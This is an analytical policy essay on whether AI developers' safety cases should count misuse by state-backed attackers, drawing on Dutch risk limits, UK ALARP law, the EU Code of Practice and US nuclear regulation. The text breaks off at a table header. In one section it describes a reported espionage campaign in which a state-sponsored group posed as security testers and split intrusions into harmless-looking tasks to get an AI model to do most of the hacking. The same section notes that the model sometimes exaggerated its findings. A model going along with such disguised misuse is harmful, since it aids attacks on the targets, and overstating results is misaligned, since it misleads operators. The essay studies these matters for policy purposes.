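Good safeguards make the excluded attackers more important to the decision. State-backed attackers account for 6 of the 16 deaths (about 38 per cent) with no safeguards, and 6 of 6.5 (about 92 per cent) with the actual safeguards. Almost all the remaining uncertainty about whether the release is acceptable then concerns attackers that the safety case doesn't discuss.

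The developer in the example has to cut the total by 1.5, but it doesn't have to build a safeguard that stops governments. It could offer the model in a way that cuts the states' share by a quarter. It could also decide not to release the model, or argue publicly for a higher limit.

Expected deaths can be added in this way even when the attacks are connected, but the chance of a very large disaster is harder to combine. Jonkman and colleagues estimated the flood risk for the whole of the Netherlands by adding up the curves for each area ringed by dikes, which assumes that different areas don't flood at the same time. But in the 1953 flood, dikes broke in about 140 places across about ten of today's areas. A single jailbreak that spread between groups of attackers could have a similar effect, and a developer using a limit like the Dutch one would have to allow for it.

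### The argument and its premises

The sum depends on a short argument:

1. The purpose of the limit is to protect people from deaths that the release would cause, whoever does the killing.
2. Excluded attackers would cause some deaths that would not happen without the release.
3. Those deaths therefore count towards the limit.

The second premise is a factual claim about uplift, and it is false for any attacker who would do exactly as much harm without the model. Such an attacker adds nothing to the total risk, so leaving them out doesn't change it.

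The first premise depends on what limit the developer has adopted. It is true of the threshold in Clymer and colleagues' example, which applies to all risk through a class of pathways. A developer could instead adopt a limit on deaths caused by novices and meet it honestly. But that developer would still have to say how much risk from other attackers it finds acceptable, because people exposed to the risk have the same interest in not being killed whether the attacker is a novice or a government. If the reason for having a limit is that everyone is entitled to some level of protection, it is hard to see why that level should depend on who the attacker is.

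Even a developer who rejected limits and released a model whenever its benefits exceeded its harms would have to count state-backed attackers, because that comparison must include all the harms. If the model in the example speeds up medical research and saves 500 lives a year, the developer should compare those lives with 6.5 deaths, and comparing them with 0.5 would still be wrong. A rule that forbids such a model over 1.5 deaths looks perverse. This is a serious objection to rigid limits, and it may be why HSE allows exceptions.

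### Sharing out the limit

A better reply is that nobody expects one party to be responsible for all of a national risk. Regulators often set a limit for the whole country and divide it among the parties that contribute to the risk, which engineers call apportionment. A developer could say that its share covers misuse by novices and that the government's share covers misuse by other governments.

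TU Delft shows how the arithmetic works. A Dutch advisory committee on flood defences proposed a national limit on the yearly death toll from an activity, which took account of both the average and the variation from year to year. To get from there to a limit for one site, the constant at the top of the fraction in the Dutch line, which is 10⁻³ for chemical plants, becomes:

$$C = \left(\frac{100\,\beta}{k\sqrt{N_a}}\right)^2$$

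Here *N_a* is the number of independent sites, *k* expresses how much the country dislikes large disasters, and *β* is lower for risks that people did not choose. With *β* at 0.03, *k* at 3 and 1,000 sites, the formula gives exactly 10⁻³. If the number of sites rose to 4,000, each site's allowance would fall to a quarter of that. (The formula may not be how the line came about. Jonkman and colleagues report that the Dutch first developed it for filling stations selling liquefied petroleum gas and later applied it to other hazardous sites.)

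The Dutch apportionment differs from the developer's proposal in two ways. First, it divides the risk by site, and each site's share includes every accident that could happen there, so an operator can't count only the accidents it is good at preventing. Second, someone is responsible for every share. If nobody were responsible for one site's share, the limit on total risk would no longer hold, even if the other 999 sites stayed within theirs.

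Dividing the risk by type of attacker could still work. Suppose the limit of 5 is split into 1 for the developer and 4 for the government. The developer meets its share with 0.5. The government would then need a way to keep the harm from state-backed attackers at 4 or below, such as intelligence work or pressure on the states concerned. If it succeeds, the total is at most 4.5, which is within the limit. If the government never accepted its share, or can't meet it, the harm from those attackers stays at 6 and the total is 6.5. A developer that knows this can't cite meeting its own share as evidence that the total is acceptable.

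Apportioning the limit can also make things harder for the developer. In the example, one release is allowed to add 5 deaths a year. If that limit instead applied to the whole country and five companies were releasing comparable models, each would get an allowance of 1, which would also have to cover any harm nobody else had taken responsibility for.

### When nobody can measure the risk

Developers may also say that state-backed misuse can't go into the sum because nobody can put a number on how many governments would try, how much the model would help them, or how many people would die. This is largely true, but it is only somewhat less true of novices, and the 0.5 in a real safety case would depend on guesses too. Jonkman and colleagues report the same problem in industrial safety, where estimates for rare accidents varied by orders of magnitude depending on the risk model and the engineer's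 judgment. The Dutch responded by prescribing a single risk model for everyone to use.

An upper bound can be enough to show that the excluded risk fits within what remains of the limit. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that analysts agree that at most ten governments have suitable programmes, that each has at most a 1 per cent chance of making an attempt in a given year, that the model raises the chance of success by at most 0.2 percentage points, and that a success kills at most 10,000 people. The release then adds at most 2 expected deaths a year from states. That brings the total to at most 2.5, which is within the limit, so excluding states doesn't change the decision even though nobody knows the true figure.

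If the analysts could agree only that the model adds at most one percentage point, the upper bound would be 10 deaths a year. That is too high to clear the release, but it does not show that the release breaks the limit, so the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. Under the rule Buhl and colleagues describe, the developer has not yet shown that the release stays within the limit.

The developer can also calculate the break-even value at which the decision would change. The example leaves room under the limit for 4.5 more expected deaths a year. For an attack that would kill a million people, the release uses up that room once it adds more than about a 1 in 220,000 yearly chance of such an attack. If one state has a 2 per cent chance of trying each year, this means raising its chance of success by about 0.02 percentage points. A biologist who can't say how much a model would help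 a weapons programme may still be quite sure that it would raise the chance of success by more than that.

This last calculation also supports the complaint that the limit is too strict. With a million lives at stake, no developer could show that it had met a limit of 5 deaths a year, and perhaps no release of a capable model would ever pass. That may justify a higher limit, but it doesn't justify keeping this one and leaving out the risk that pushes the total over it, because people outside the company would then believe they were better protected than they are.

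As uncertainty about a hazard grows, HSE favours stricter measures, particularly where the harm would be irreversible, and may give more weight to how bad the consequences would be than to how likely they are. It also warns against "paralysis by analysis", which means using the wish for more information as an excuse not to decide.

### Harm that other people choose

The most interesting objection is a moral one. Unlike a leaking tank, a government that releases a pathogen chooses to do so, and most people would hold it responsible for the deaths. On this view, the limit should include accidents and perhaps carelessness, but not harm that results from someone else's free choice. Limits such as HSE's came from accidents, so a developer who excludes such harm isn't obviously misreading them.

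Novices also choose to cause harm. A graduate who uses a model to make a virus is as responsible for it as a minister who orders the same thing. If harm didn't count when other people chose it, the 0.5 from novices would drop out of the sum along with the 6 from governments, and a misuse safety case would have nothing to measure. A developer that counts novices therefore needs some other difference to justify excluding only governments, such as the existence of armies, treaties and intelligence services that deal with governments. The question is then again whether one of those institutions has actually taken on its share.

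The objection also treats the limit as a way of assigning blame, but the limit's main use is to state how much danger people will be exposed to. Two parties can be responsible for the same death, and the attacker's guilt doesn't make the death less likely. HSE's rule is that the duty to control a risk usually falls on whoever creates it or is in a position to prevent or reduce it. HSE wasn't writing about crimes by foreign governments, so the rule is only suggestive here. But a developer that can decide whether to release a model is at least in a position to reduce the risk.

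A version of the objection that is harder to answer is that counting harm by hostile governments gives those governments some control over what the company may sell. A state could make a release unacceptable by becoming more aggressive, and the public would lose the benefits. This drawback might justify an exception for a particular model, made openly by somebody with the authority to make it. HSE notes that what people will tolerate may differ between peace and war. But to decide whether the benefits are worth the risk, whoever grants the exception needs to know that the total is 6.5.

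### The EU Code of Practice

The nearest thing to a total-risk rule for AI is in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code, which independent experts drafted, applies to the most advanced models. Developers may sign the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, or show it another way. According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, the Act's underlying rules applied to new models from 2 August 2025, and the Commission was to begin enforcing them a year later.

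Measure 4.1 requires a developer that signs the Code to describe how it will decide whether its model's risks are acceptable. The developer must apply this test to each "systemic risk" (roughly, a large-scale harm specific to the most capable models) and to the "overall systemic risk". It must add a safety margin that allows for, among other things, attackers getting around its safeguards. Under Measure 4.2, it may go ahead with developing, selling or using the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must act, for example by restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model, and must add safeguards and reassess the risks.

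These rules seem to cover every kind of attacker. Neither measure exempts harm done by governments, and the test for overall risk would make little sense if a developer could exclude part of the risk beforehand. The Code's list of things that may give rise to systemic risk includes the potential "number, capacity, and motivation" of malicious actors. Its entry on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons specifically mentions the dangers that a model makes it much easier for malicious actors to get started and that it greatly increases the harm they can do. The first mainly describes novices, while the second better fits a state that already has a weapons programme.

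In practice the rule is much looser than HSE's. The Code sets no numerical limit, and developers write their own criteria. For the main categories of risk, a developer must define tiers by what the model can do, so it could bring the exclusion back by basing a tier on how much the model helps beginners. Risk estimates may be qualitative, and ratings such as "moderate" and "low" can't be added up and compared with a limit. The Code also has a lighter procedure for models no riskier than one already assessed as acceptable. However, the developer must justify how its tiers ensure that the overall risk is acceptable, so if they mention only beginners, it would have to explain what it had concluded about everyone else.

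The Code does ask developers to name attackers, but for a different purpose. Under Measure 6.1, each developer sets a Security Goal that specifies whom its security measures are meant to keep out. The goal must cover insiders, "other expected threat actors" and outsiders unconnected with any state, whom the Code describes as comparable to about ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and substantial hacking infrastructure. The Code doesn't name state-backed thieves here, so the goal must cover them only if the developer expects them.

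The Security Goal concerns theft and unauthorised access, so it doesn't determine which users' misuse a developer must count. It sets a design scope, but the commitment it belongs to has the wider aim of ensuring that the risks from theft and unauthorised access are acceptable, with no exception for thieves outside the goal. A developer could therefore properly set a goal that left out the most capable states and still have to count what those states would do with a stolen model.

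METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what a policy that draws mainly on the Code might look like. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has its imaginary developer assess each risk and the overall risk before going ahead. One example tier covers a model that can carry out damaging cyberattacks by itself at no more than the cost of hiring human experts. The threshold is a 50% success rate on hacking problems that would take a median expert eight hours. This definition doesn't name an attacker, so it doesn't exclude any, but it also doesn't set a limit on harm. METR says it doesn't believe the example would reduce risks to acceptable levels.

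### Has a developer published a total?

Two reviews of developers' policies as they stood in 2025 found no limit like the 5 in the example. The Future of Life Institute compared eight companies with Measure 4.1 and found no published safety framework for three of them, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta defined their thresholds by what a model can do or enable, and gave no figure for expected harm. Meta's highest level, for instance, covers models that could "uniquely enable" a complete catastrophic scenario.

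Of the five companies with frameworks, only xAI gave numbers for what it would accept. Its model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and to be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. These numbers limit how the model behaves in a test, and converting them into total risk requires knowing who asks the questions, how often, and what they do with the answers. At a rate just under 1 in 20, a team that asked 1,000 such questions might get nearly 50 answers.

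Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the policies of twelve developers against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25 per cent on setting a risk tolerance, which they think a developer should express as a probability and severity of harm. Many of the policies used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without explaining how to measure them. The scores are based on the written policies, so a company may still use a figure internally. Anthropic's 2026 card for Mythos 5, which is later than both reviews, doesn't give a total either.

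Stelling and colleagues argue that a company without a stated risk tolerance still has one, because its choice of safeguards determines how much risk it accepts. If a developer designs its safeguards for novices, the tolerance implied by a release includes the risk from state-backed attackers using the model. People outside the company can't tell how large that risk is. They also can't work out how small it would need to be for the release to be acceptable, as they could with a published limit of 5 and an estimate of 0.5.

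## Does the duty to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable cover them?

A limit on total risk needs a number, and reviewers have found no such number in AI developers' policies. British safety law has a test that can work without one, which engineers call ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). Employers must keep reducing the risks their work creates until the burden of any further measure would be grossly out of proportion to the risk it removes. They apply the test to one measure at a time, so a developer could use it to judge measures against state-backed attackers without first deciding how much total risk to accept.

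### A mine road in 1949

The test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a case that a miner's widow brought over an unsafe underground road. According to CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board [1949] 1 All ER 743 (CA)* (2017), a charity's summary of the judgment, the Coal Mines Act 1911 required owners to secure the roof and sides of every underground road. An owner could escape liability only by proving that doing so was not "reasonably practicable".

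The Court of Appeal had to decide what "reasonably practicable" meant. Lord Justice Asquith said the risk must be weighed against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The owner has a defence if he can show a "gross disproportion" between them, with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice. Lord Justice Tucker added that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should carry. An owner therefore can't refuse a measure just because the sacrifice slightly outweighs the risk.

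The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 made it a general duty for employers to protect their staff, and members of the public whom their work may affect, so far as is reasonably practicable. HSE applies the same tests to that phrase as to ALARP, and judgments from before 1974 still shape how lawyers read it, according to *Reasonably practicable*, a textbook chapter. In a 1993 case about the Science Museum, the Court of Appeal held that "risk" in the Act means the possibility of danger, so nobody has to come to harm before the duty applies.

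ALARP matters most in the middle of the regulator's three bands. HSE calls a risk there tolerable only if the employer has assessed it on the best available evidence, has reduced it as low as reasonably practicable, and reviews it as new techniques appear. In the bottom band HSE seldom presses for further reductions, although employers must still take any reasonably practicable measure. If the developer in the previous section cut its total to 4 expected deaths a year, under its limit of 5, it would still have to look for further measures.

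### Why the safeguards' original target doesn't matter

Under ALARP, an employer weighs each measure it could take against the harm the measure would prevent. The purpose of its existing safeguards doesn't affect that comparison. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist*, written for inspectors who review companies' calculations, states that if a measure aimed at one type of accident also reduces other risks, the company should count all the benefits. A developer that hires a monitoring team to catch amateurs, and finds it sometimes catches government hackers too, should count both benefits.

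A developer that excludes state-backed attackers from this comparison assigns no value to protecting people from them. Any measure that works mainly against states will then look too expensive, however little it costs.

HSE requires employers to consider only reasonably foreseeable events and behaviour, and only risks that they can control or whose consequences they can reduce. Neither condition excludes much misuse by attackers whom AI safeguards were not built to stop. Anthropic has written about state weapons programmes and caught a state-sponsored group using its product, so it could hardly call such misuse unforeseeable. A developer can't control a government's decision to attack, but HSE expects sites with major hazards to consider severe earthquakes, which they can't control either, because the consequences could be so bad.

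HSE's example of a risk outside an employer's control is a railway that raises its fares. Some passengers may then drive instead, which is more dangerous, but the railway doesn't have to allow for that, because fares are only one of many things that affect how people travel. Unlike the car crashes, which happen on other people's roads, misuse of a hosted model happens on the developer's own servers, where the developer can inspect requests and refuse them. The developer would therefore have a weaker case for saying that foreign governments' choices are just as far beyond its control.

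The duty also does not require the developer to defeat every attacker. A company that has taken every measure whose cost is not grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk has complied, even if a determined state still gets past its safeguards. The duty wouldn't require the perfect safeguards that Anthropic argued against in 2025, but a developer would have to explain why it had rejected particular measures.

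### A measure that costs £4 million

Suppose a developer could pay £4 million a year for a team to investigate suspicious accounts. Its analysts estimate, to use illustrative numbers, that the team would prevent an expected 0.5 deaths a year caused by state-backed attackers and 0.1 caused by novices.

To compare deaths with money, the developer needs a value for each death prevented. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* gives £2,264,000 for a fatal injury at work, at 2025 prices. About three-quarters of this is for the human loss, and the rest is for costs such as lost output. Such a figure values small reductions in risk and doesn't put a price on anyone's life. HSE has explained that a value of £1 million means cutting an average person's risk of death by 1 in 100,000 is worth about £10 to them.

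| Attackers the developer counts | Expected deaths prevented a year | Value of preventing them | Cost divided by value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices only | 0.1 | £226,400 | 17.7 |
| State-backed attackers only | 0.5 | £1,132,000 | 3.5 |
| Both | 0.6 | £1,358,400 | 2.9 |

The developer can refuse to pay for the team only if the ratio in the last column is grossly disproportionate. HSE has no formula for this, but its inspectors start from rules of thumb it gave the 1987 public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. For risks to workers, the cost may be up to 3 times the benefit. For risks to the public, the factor is 2 if the risk is low and 10 if it is high.

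If the developer counts only novices, the ratio of 17.7 is too high by any of these standards, and it can turn the team down. If it counts everyone, the ratio is 2.9, so it must hire the team at a factor of 10 but need not at a factor of 2. The result is the same if it counts only state-backed attackers, because the deaths they cause would justify spending about £2.3 million a year at a factor of 2 and £11.3 million at a factor of 10.

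The case for a factor of 2 is that 0.6 deaths a year, spread over a whole population, is a tiny risk to each person. But HSE also wants the factor to reflect how many people could die at once, because society minds one accident that kills ten people more than ten accidents that kill one each. The checklist's example is a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340, with a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000. It uses a factor of 10, and a company would have to justify using a smaller one. A developer worried about weapons that could kill thousands should probably start near 10 as well.

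Even with the factor of 10, spending in HSE's example is limited. Eliminating the risk of an explosion over the plant's 25-year life is worth £9,283 in avoided deaths and injuries, so the company might reasonably have to spend up to about £93,000. A very unlikely attack may likewise justify only a modest safeguard.

The estimate of 0.5 deaths is also very uncertain. HSE notes that the inputs to such calculations may be wrong by a factor of 3 or more. If the ratio is above the chosen factor but less than 3 times it, and the company hasn't already used the most pessimistic inputs, the result isn't convincing evidence that a measure is impracticable. If the chosen factor is 2, the ratio for state-backed attackers is only about 1.8 times that. The developer would have to show that the team was poor value even on more pessimistic assumptions about states, which it can't do without studying them.

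### Which measures affect a state-backed user?

The calculation matters only if some measures work against governments. The best-known evidence that some do is the Claude Code espionage campaign, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it called GTG-1002.

By Anthropic's account, staff noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and took ten days to work out its extent. They banned accounts as they found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. The operators had posed as employees of a security firm doing defensive tests, and had split the intrusions into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people making a handful of important decisions. The attackers succeeded against a few targets. Anthropic also said that Claude sometimes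 exaggerated its findings or produced login details that didn't work.

Some outside security researchers doubted that the model had done so much by itself. They also complained that Anthropic published no technical indicators, such as network addresses or file signatures, that others could use to check the story or look for the same group.

Their first doubt, that Claude contributed less than Anthropic thought, makes little difference to ALARP. If they are right, stopping the group prevented less harm, but Anthropic's staff still found a state-backed user and cut it off. A more awkward problem is that the evidence comes almost entirely from the company that sells the model, and nobody knows how many similar groups it missed. The complaint about indicators concerns a measure Anthropic did not take. Publishing them would take little effort, so it would need a good reason not to, such as the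 risk of revealing its detection methods to the attackers.

Monitoring works best against users who need many answers, as these operators did, and may miss a weapons scientist who needs only one. A ban hinders a government less than it hinders an amateur, because the government can open another account, but a ban still interrupts the work and may expose identities that took time to build.

Identity checks have a similar weakness, since an intelligence service can supply convincing documents. Checking every customer might also be too expensive for what it achieves. HSE tells inspectors that a measure too costly across a whole system may still be reasonably practicable at the locations with the highest risk. A developer could apply the same reasoning to users, for example by running thorough checks only on people who want help with advanced biology or with breaking into networks. Regional limits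 are cheap but easy to evade. The group used Claude even though Anthropic didn't offer it in China.

Other measures don't depend on identifying the attacker. Anthropic's warnings to the targets could reduce the damage even where the intrusion had succeeded. In the formula from Clymer and colleagues, this lowers *D*, the damage from a successful attempt. If a developer gives software makers a new model some weeks before everyone else, they can repair flaws that it finds, and no attacker, however capable, can use a repaired flaw. Early access helps much less in biology, where a vaccine may take far longer to develop.

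A developer can also leave dangerous abilities out of the model. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, suggest changing how developers train models to limit what they can do with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This would work even against a thief who had copied the model and escaped all monitoring. It has greater drawbacks, since the model might also become less useful to honest scientists. It resembles what HSE calls inherently safer design, which means removing a hazard rather than relying on controls to contain it. HSE accepts that adding a safety measure to an existing plant can cost more than designing it in. A developer that first considers state attackers just before release will find some of the best measures have become expensive.

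Estimates of all these benefits need to account for how the attacker responds. If a banned group is back at work within two days, the ban prevented two days' harm, and the 0.5 in the example should allow for that.

### Does the duty cover deliberate attacks?

Judges and regulators developed ALARP for hazards such as collapsing roofs, leaking tanks and unguarded machines, which don't adapt to safeguards as attackers do. Feakins and colleagues note that safety cases and security cases have historically been separate fields, despite efforts to combine them, and they think the idea of a "national security safety case" would surprise safety engineers. A developer could fairly argue that applying the duty to misuse by hostile governments stretches it.

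Parliament has since applied the same words to deliberate attacks. In 2017 a bomber killed 22 people at Manchester Arena, and four years later the chair of the public inquiry criticised the lack of a duty to identify and reduce the risk of terrorism. The explanatory notes to the *Terrorism (Protection Of Premises) Act 2025* (2025) describe how this led to a law for venues and events. The law's standard duty is to have procedures, so far as is reasonably practicable, for getting people out, bringing them inside, locking the building and telling them what is happening.

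Larger venues, where it is reasonable to expect 800 or more people to be present at least occasionally, will have to do more. According to the law firm CMS's guide, *New legislation to protect certain larger premises and events from terrorist attacks*, they must take reasonably practicable measures to make an attack harder and to reduce the harm if one happens. These duties are not yet in force. Foot Anstey's *Martyn’s Law* (the Act's popular name) reports that the government intends to give venues at least 24 months from April 2025 to prepare.

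The Act shows that reasonable practicability can work as a standard against intelligent attackers. An arena that can't stop a trained bomber must still plan its exits, because the plan will save lives whoever the bomber is. American rules similarly require designers of new reactors to assess the effects of a deliberate crash by a large airliner.

According to the notes to the *Terrorism (Protection Of Premises) Act 2025*, however, no legal obligation to consider terrorist attacks previously existed across the range of premises the Act covers. Parliament evidently thought the general duty of 1974 was not enough, since it passed a new law. The Act therefore supports applying ALARP to attackers as a matter of policy more than it supports reading the 1974 duty as already covering them.

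An AI developer also differs from an arena because its model can add to the danger by making a weapons programme more capable, whereas the arena is only the target. If it is reasonable to expect the arena to spend something on protecting people from an attacker it did nothing to help, it is hard to see why the developer should spend nothing.

### Is holding the model back a measure?

HSE's preferred order for dealing with hazards begins with avoiding them, for instance by substituting something safer. HSE also rejects the idea that a company may pursue any activity simply because measures exist to control its risks, particularly when those risks are very uncertain. Withholding a model, or some of its abilities, is therefore one of the measures to consider.

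HSE doesn't use ALARP to close whole industries. Its inspectors can reject a design if a safer one is reasonably practicable, but not if rejecting it would make the "very essence or ethos" of the business impossible. HSE left Parliament to decide whether the benefits of nuclear power justified its risks, but said its inspectors would not license a reactor of the type that exploded at Chernobyl, because the design was inherently unsafe.

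The essence of an AI company's business is presumably selling AI assistance, which it can do without offering a particular model to anonymous customers with all its abilities enabled. An inspector following HSE's approach could object to that form of release and ask for another, such as vetted access or a version without advanced biology. Even if the company held back the whole model, it might still have older ones to sell.

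Withholding a successful model is also very expensive, and ALARP takes that cost into account. In the previous section's example, the release added 6.5 expected deaths a year. Preventing them is worth about £14.7 million a year, or £147 million at a factor of 10. If withholding the model would lose the company £500 million a year, ALARP doesn't require it. The limit of 5 still rules the release out, because HSE doesn't allow a cost-benefit sum to justify an intolerable risk. A developer that relied on ALARP alone could therefore release a very profitable model even when the risk was intolerable.

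The result changes if the excluded attackers are dangerous enough. In the earlier example, a state programme with a small chance of killing a million people added 1,000 expected deaths a year. At a factor of 10, preventing those deaths would justify a sacrifice of about £22.6 billion a year, more than most companies could lose by withholding one model. Whether ALARP requires withholding a model may therefore depend mainly on the attackers the developer left out.

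A short delay costs less, but the company has to calculate that cost honestly. When a safety measure interrupts production, HSE lets a company count output that it has lost for good. For output that it will sell later, such as oil left in the ground during repairs, the company can count little more than the lost interest. Delaying an AI model can cause both kinds of loss. Customers who wait a month may still buy it, but if competitors will overtake the model within a year, the company loses a month of its best earnings. HSE also disregards whether a particular company can afford the measure.

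The rules work less well for benefits to the public. HSE counts only the costs that fall on the company, so a cancer researcher's lost time would count only as lost subscription revenue. A model that speeds up medicine may do most of its good for people who never pay the developer. HSE's rule for measures that move a risk from one group to another helps a little. Under it, if blocking biology questions also slows work on vaccines against the same weapons, the company should subtract that harm from the measure's benefit. Somebody would still have to weigh the wider benefits when deciding whether to withhold a model altogether, and HSE would leave that to the political system.

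### Law or analogy?

For most AI developers, ALARP is an analogy rather than a legal duty, because the 1974 Act is British law and Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta are American companies. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and the Act's duty to members of the public is wide enough that a lawyer could try to apply it to the company. But a prosecution over what a foreign government did with a chatbot would go far beyond the cases that HSE describes. So far, HSE's interest in AI seems to concern workplaces. Its board minutes record that its approach equips inspectors to assess how employers manage risks, including where AI is in use (HSE, 2026).

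HSE is revising its 2001 ALARP guidelines for inspectors but has no plans to change the principles behind the three bands (HSE, 2025).

Developers have nonetheless given people a reason to hold them to the analogy. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have adopted safety cases in their policies, and the researchers who proposed safety cases for AI justified them by their record in industries such as nuclear power. Feakins and colleagues argue that this justification fails if developers adopt the name without the methods. In Britain, one of those methods is ALARP. HSE can require a company to show in its safety case that its control measures meet this standard, sometimes by comparing the cost of options with the risk they would remove. A safety case that covers only novices includes no such comparison for measures that would work against states.

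Most companies can meet the duty by following established good practice, without weighing the risk against the money, time and trouble of reducing it. Nobody has yet established good practice for protecting the public from governments that misuse AI models, so a developer would have to do that weighing itself. Pointing out that its competitors exclude the same attackers wouldn't be enough, because HSE warns that even a universal practice in an industry may not reduce risks far enough.

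## How do nuclear regulators divide attackers between the operator and the state?

Under section 50.13 of the US federal nuclear regulations, a company applying to build a reactor doesn't have to add "design features or other measures for the specific purpose of protection" against attacks on the plant by an enemy of the United States, "whether a foreign government or other person". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (1967) established this exclusion, and its *Attacks and destructive acts* (2007) extends it to newer kinds of licence. This is probably the clearest precedent for an AI developer that wants to leave state-backed attackers out of its deployment decisions.

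### A lawsuit about Cuba

In 1966 Florida Power & Light applied to build two reactors at Turkey Point, about 25 miles south of Miami. Paul Siegel, who lived in Miami, asked to take part in the licensing hearing because he feared that Cuba might bomb the reactors. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, describes the dispute in *Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1968). Siegel wanted the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then licensed reactors, to consider the chance of an attack between 1970 and 2011, the years the company expected to run the reactors, not just world conditions in 1967.

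The hearing board let Siegel take part, but asked the AEC whether it should consider enemy attack. Six days later the AEC told it not to, because a proposed rule already settled the matter. The board approved the reactors and stated that it had not considered enemy action in finding them compatible with national security and public safety. As worded, section 50.13 limits only design scope, meaning what an applicant must build. At Turkey Point the AEC also took enemy attack out of the decision scope, so nobody at the hearing weighed the harm that a Cuban bomb might do.

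The AEC reasoned that a civilian company couldn't predict how an enemy would attack, or design a reactor to withstand every modern weapon. It said countries traditionally leave that problem to their armed forces, with all citizens sharing the burden. Much of the relevant information was secret, and the AEC didn't want to discuss the rest in public hearings. It added that the containment building and rapid shutdown systems, which engineers had designed for accidents, might also help in an attack.

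The court upheld both the permits and the rule in August 1968. It had to decide whether Congress had given the AEC the authority to leave out enemy attack, and it found nothing in the law that required the AEC to consider it. According to Judge McGowan, Congress expected an applicant to prove that its plant was secure against "his own treachery, negligence, or incapacity", but not against whatever a foreign enemy might be able to do in 1984. The AEC had essentially decided that a heavier burden would stifle civilian nuclear power, and the court saw no conflict with what Congress wanted.

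The judges ruled that a public body to which Congress had given unusually broad powers could exclude the attacker. They didn't find that the danger was small or that the exclusion was wise. No AI developer has that body's powers, so the case gives more support to a government that excludes an attacker than to a company that does so.

Siegel also pointed to a 1957 law that provided private insurance and government indemnities for people harmed by reactor accidents but excluded claims arising from an act of war. The court gave this little weight, but it suggests that the state did not take on all of the excluded risk. People near Turkey Point depended on the armed forces to prevent an attack, and the scheme would not have compensated them if the armed forces had failed.

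### Where the guards' job ends

Operators must still defend their plants against some attackers despite Section 50.13. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which succeeded the AEC, sets a design basis threat, a description of the attackers an operator must be able to defend its site against. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities*, a 2014 briefing for Congress, the NRC publishes only the general characteristics of these attackers and keeps details such as their weapons and ammunition in classified documents. The NRC wrote the first design basis threat in the late 1970s and meant it to be consistent with the 1967 rule.

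After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) raised the level of threat that operators must defend against. In April 2003 it ordered them to prepare for the largest threat that a private guard force could reasonably be expected to defend against under existing law. In 2005 Congress told the NRC to consider twelve factors in a further revision, including modern weapons and attackers who know how a plant works. The resulting *Design Basis Threat* (2007) requires operators to prepare for several teams of attackers who come from different directions, know which equipment to hit, and are willing to kill and to die. The attackers may also arrive by boat, or combine a vehicle bomb with an assault. World Nuclear News' *NRC updates terrorism regulations* also lists computer attacks on safety systems.

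Operators must show that their defences work. At least once every three years, a mock attack force tries to get into each plant and simulate damage to a set of vital equipment. The NRC ran 23 of these inspections in 2012 and found deficiencies in 11. In one exercise, the attackers simulated damage to a complete set. A plant that fails must promptly add security measures. AI developers' red teams do a similar job, but the developer usually chooses which attackers they imitate.

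Critics object that the NRC bases the threat on what guards can do rather than on what attackers can do. They say the threat omits weapons that terrorists use, such as rocket-propelled grenades, and falls short of the worst credible threat that intelligence agencies have identified. Public Citizen, a consumer group, argued in a court brief against basing the rule on what a private force can reasonably be expected to handle. A staff proposal to give the imagined attackers more capabilities reportedly failed in January 2009 because the commissioners split 2–2.

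The critics are right if the line is meant to measure how much danger the public faces, because the strength of the guards should not affect where it is drawn. If the line only divides up the work, it makes sense to draw it at the limit of what the guards can handle, provided that somebody else can deal with stronger attackers.

The government handles at least part of the defense of nuclear plants against attack. The NRC relies on the military and other federal bodies for active protection against attacks from the air, and the Department of Homeland Security coordinates the wider effort against terrorism. Plants also have joint plans with local, state and federal forces for attacks that might overwhelm their own guards.

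### Duties that survive the exclusion

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission excludes some attacks, such as those by aircraft, from the design basis threat but still makes companies prepare for them. Its *Consideration of Aircraft Impacts for New Nuclear Power Reactors* gives two reasons for excluding aircraft: it is unreasonable to expect private guards with legal weapons to stop an airliner, and such an attack resembles one by an enemy of the United States, which section 50.13 already covers.

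But in February 2002 the NRC had ordered every operating plant to prepare for large fires and explosions from any cause, including an aircraft impact. Operators have to plan how they would fight the fire, keep the reactor core and spent fuel cool, and limit any release of radioactivity. The NRC treats these plans as part of "adequate protection", the minimum level of safety the law requires. So operators have to limit the damage from an aircraft impact even though they don't have to keep the plane away.

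In June 2009 the NRC added section 50.150, which applies only to new reactors. The company must assess what would happen if a large commercial aircraft hit its design. It must include features that would keep the core cooled or the containment intact, and protect the spent fuel in the same way, while relying less on the plant's staff. The duty applies "to the extent practical", which is close in spirit to ALARP.

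The NRC didn't apply this rule to existing reactors. It thought the fire plans were enough, and it had already rejected a petition from the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group, to surround plants with barriers of steel beams and cables. In 2007, before the rule was final, Westinghouse proposed lining the concrete shield building of one of its reactor designs with steel plates.

| Kind of attack | What the operator or designer must do | What the state does |
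|---|---|---|
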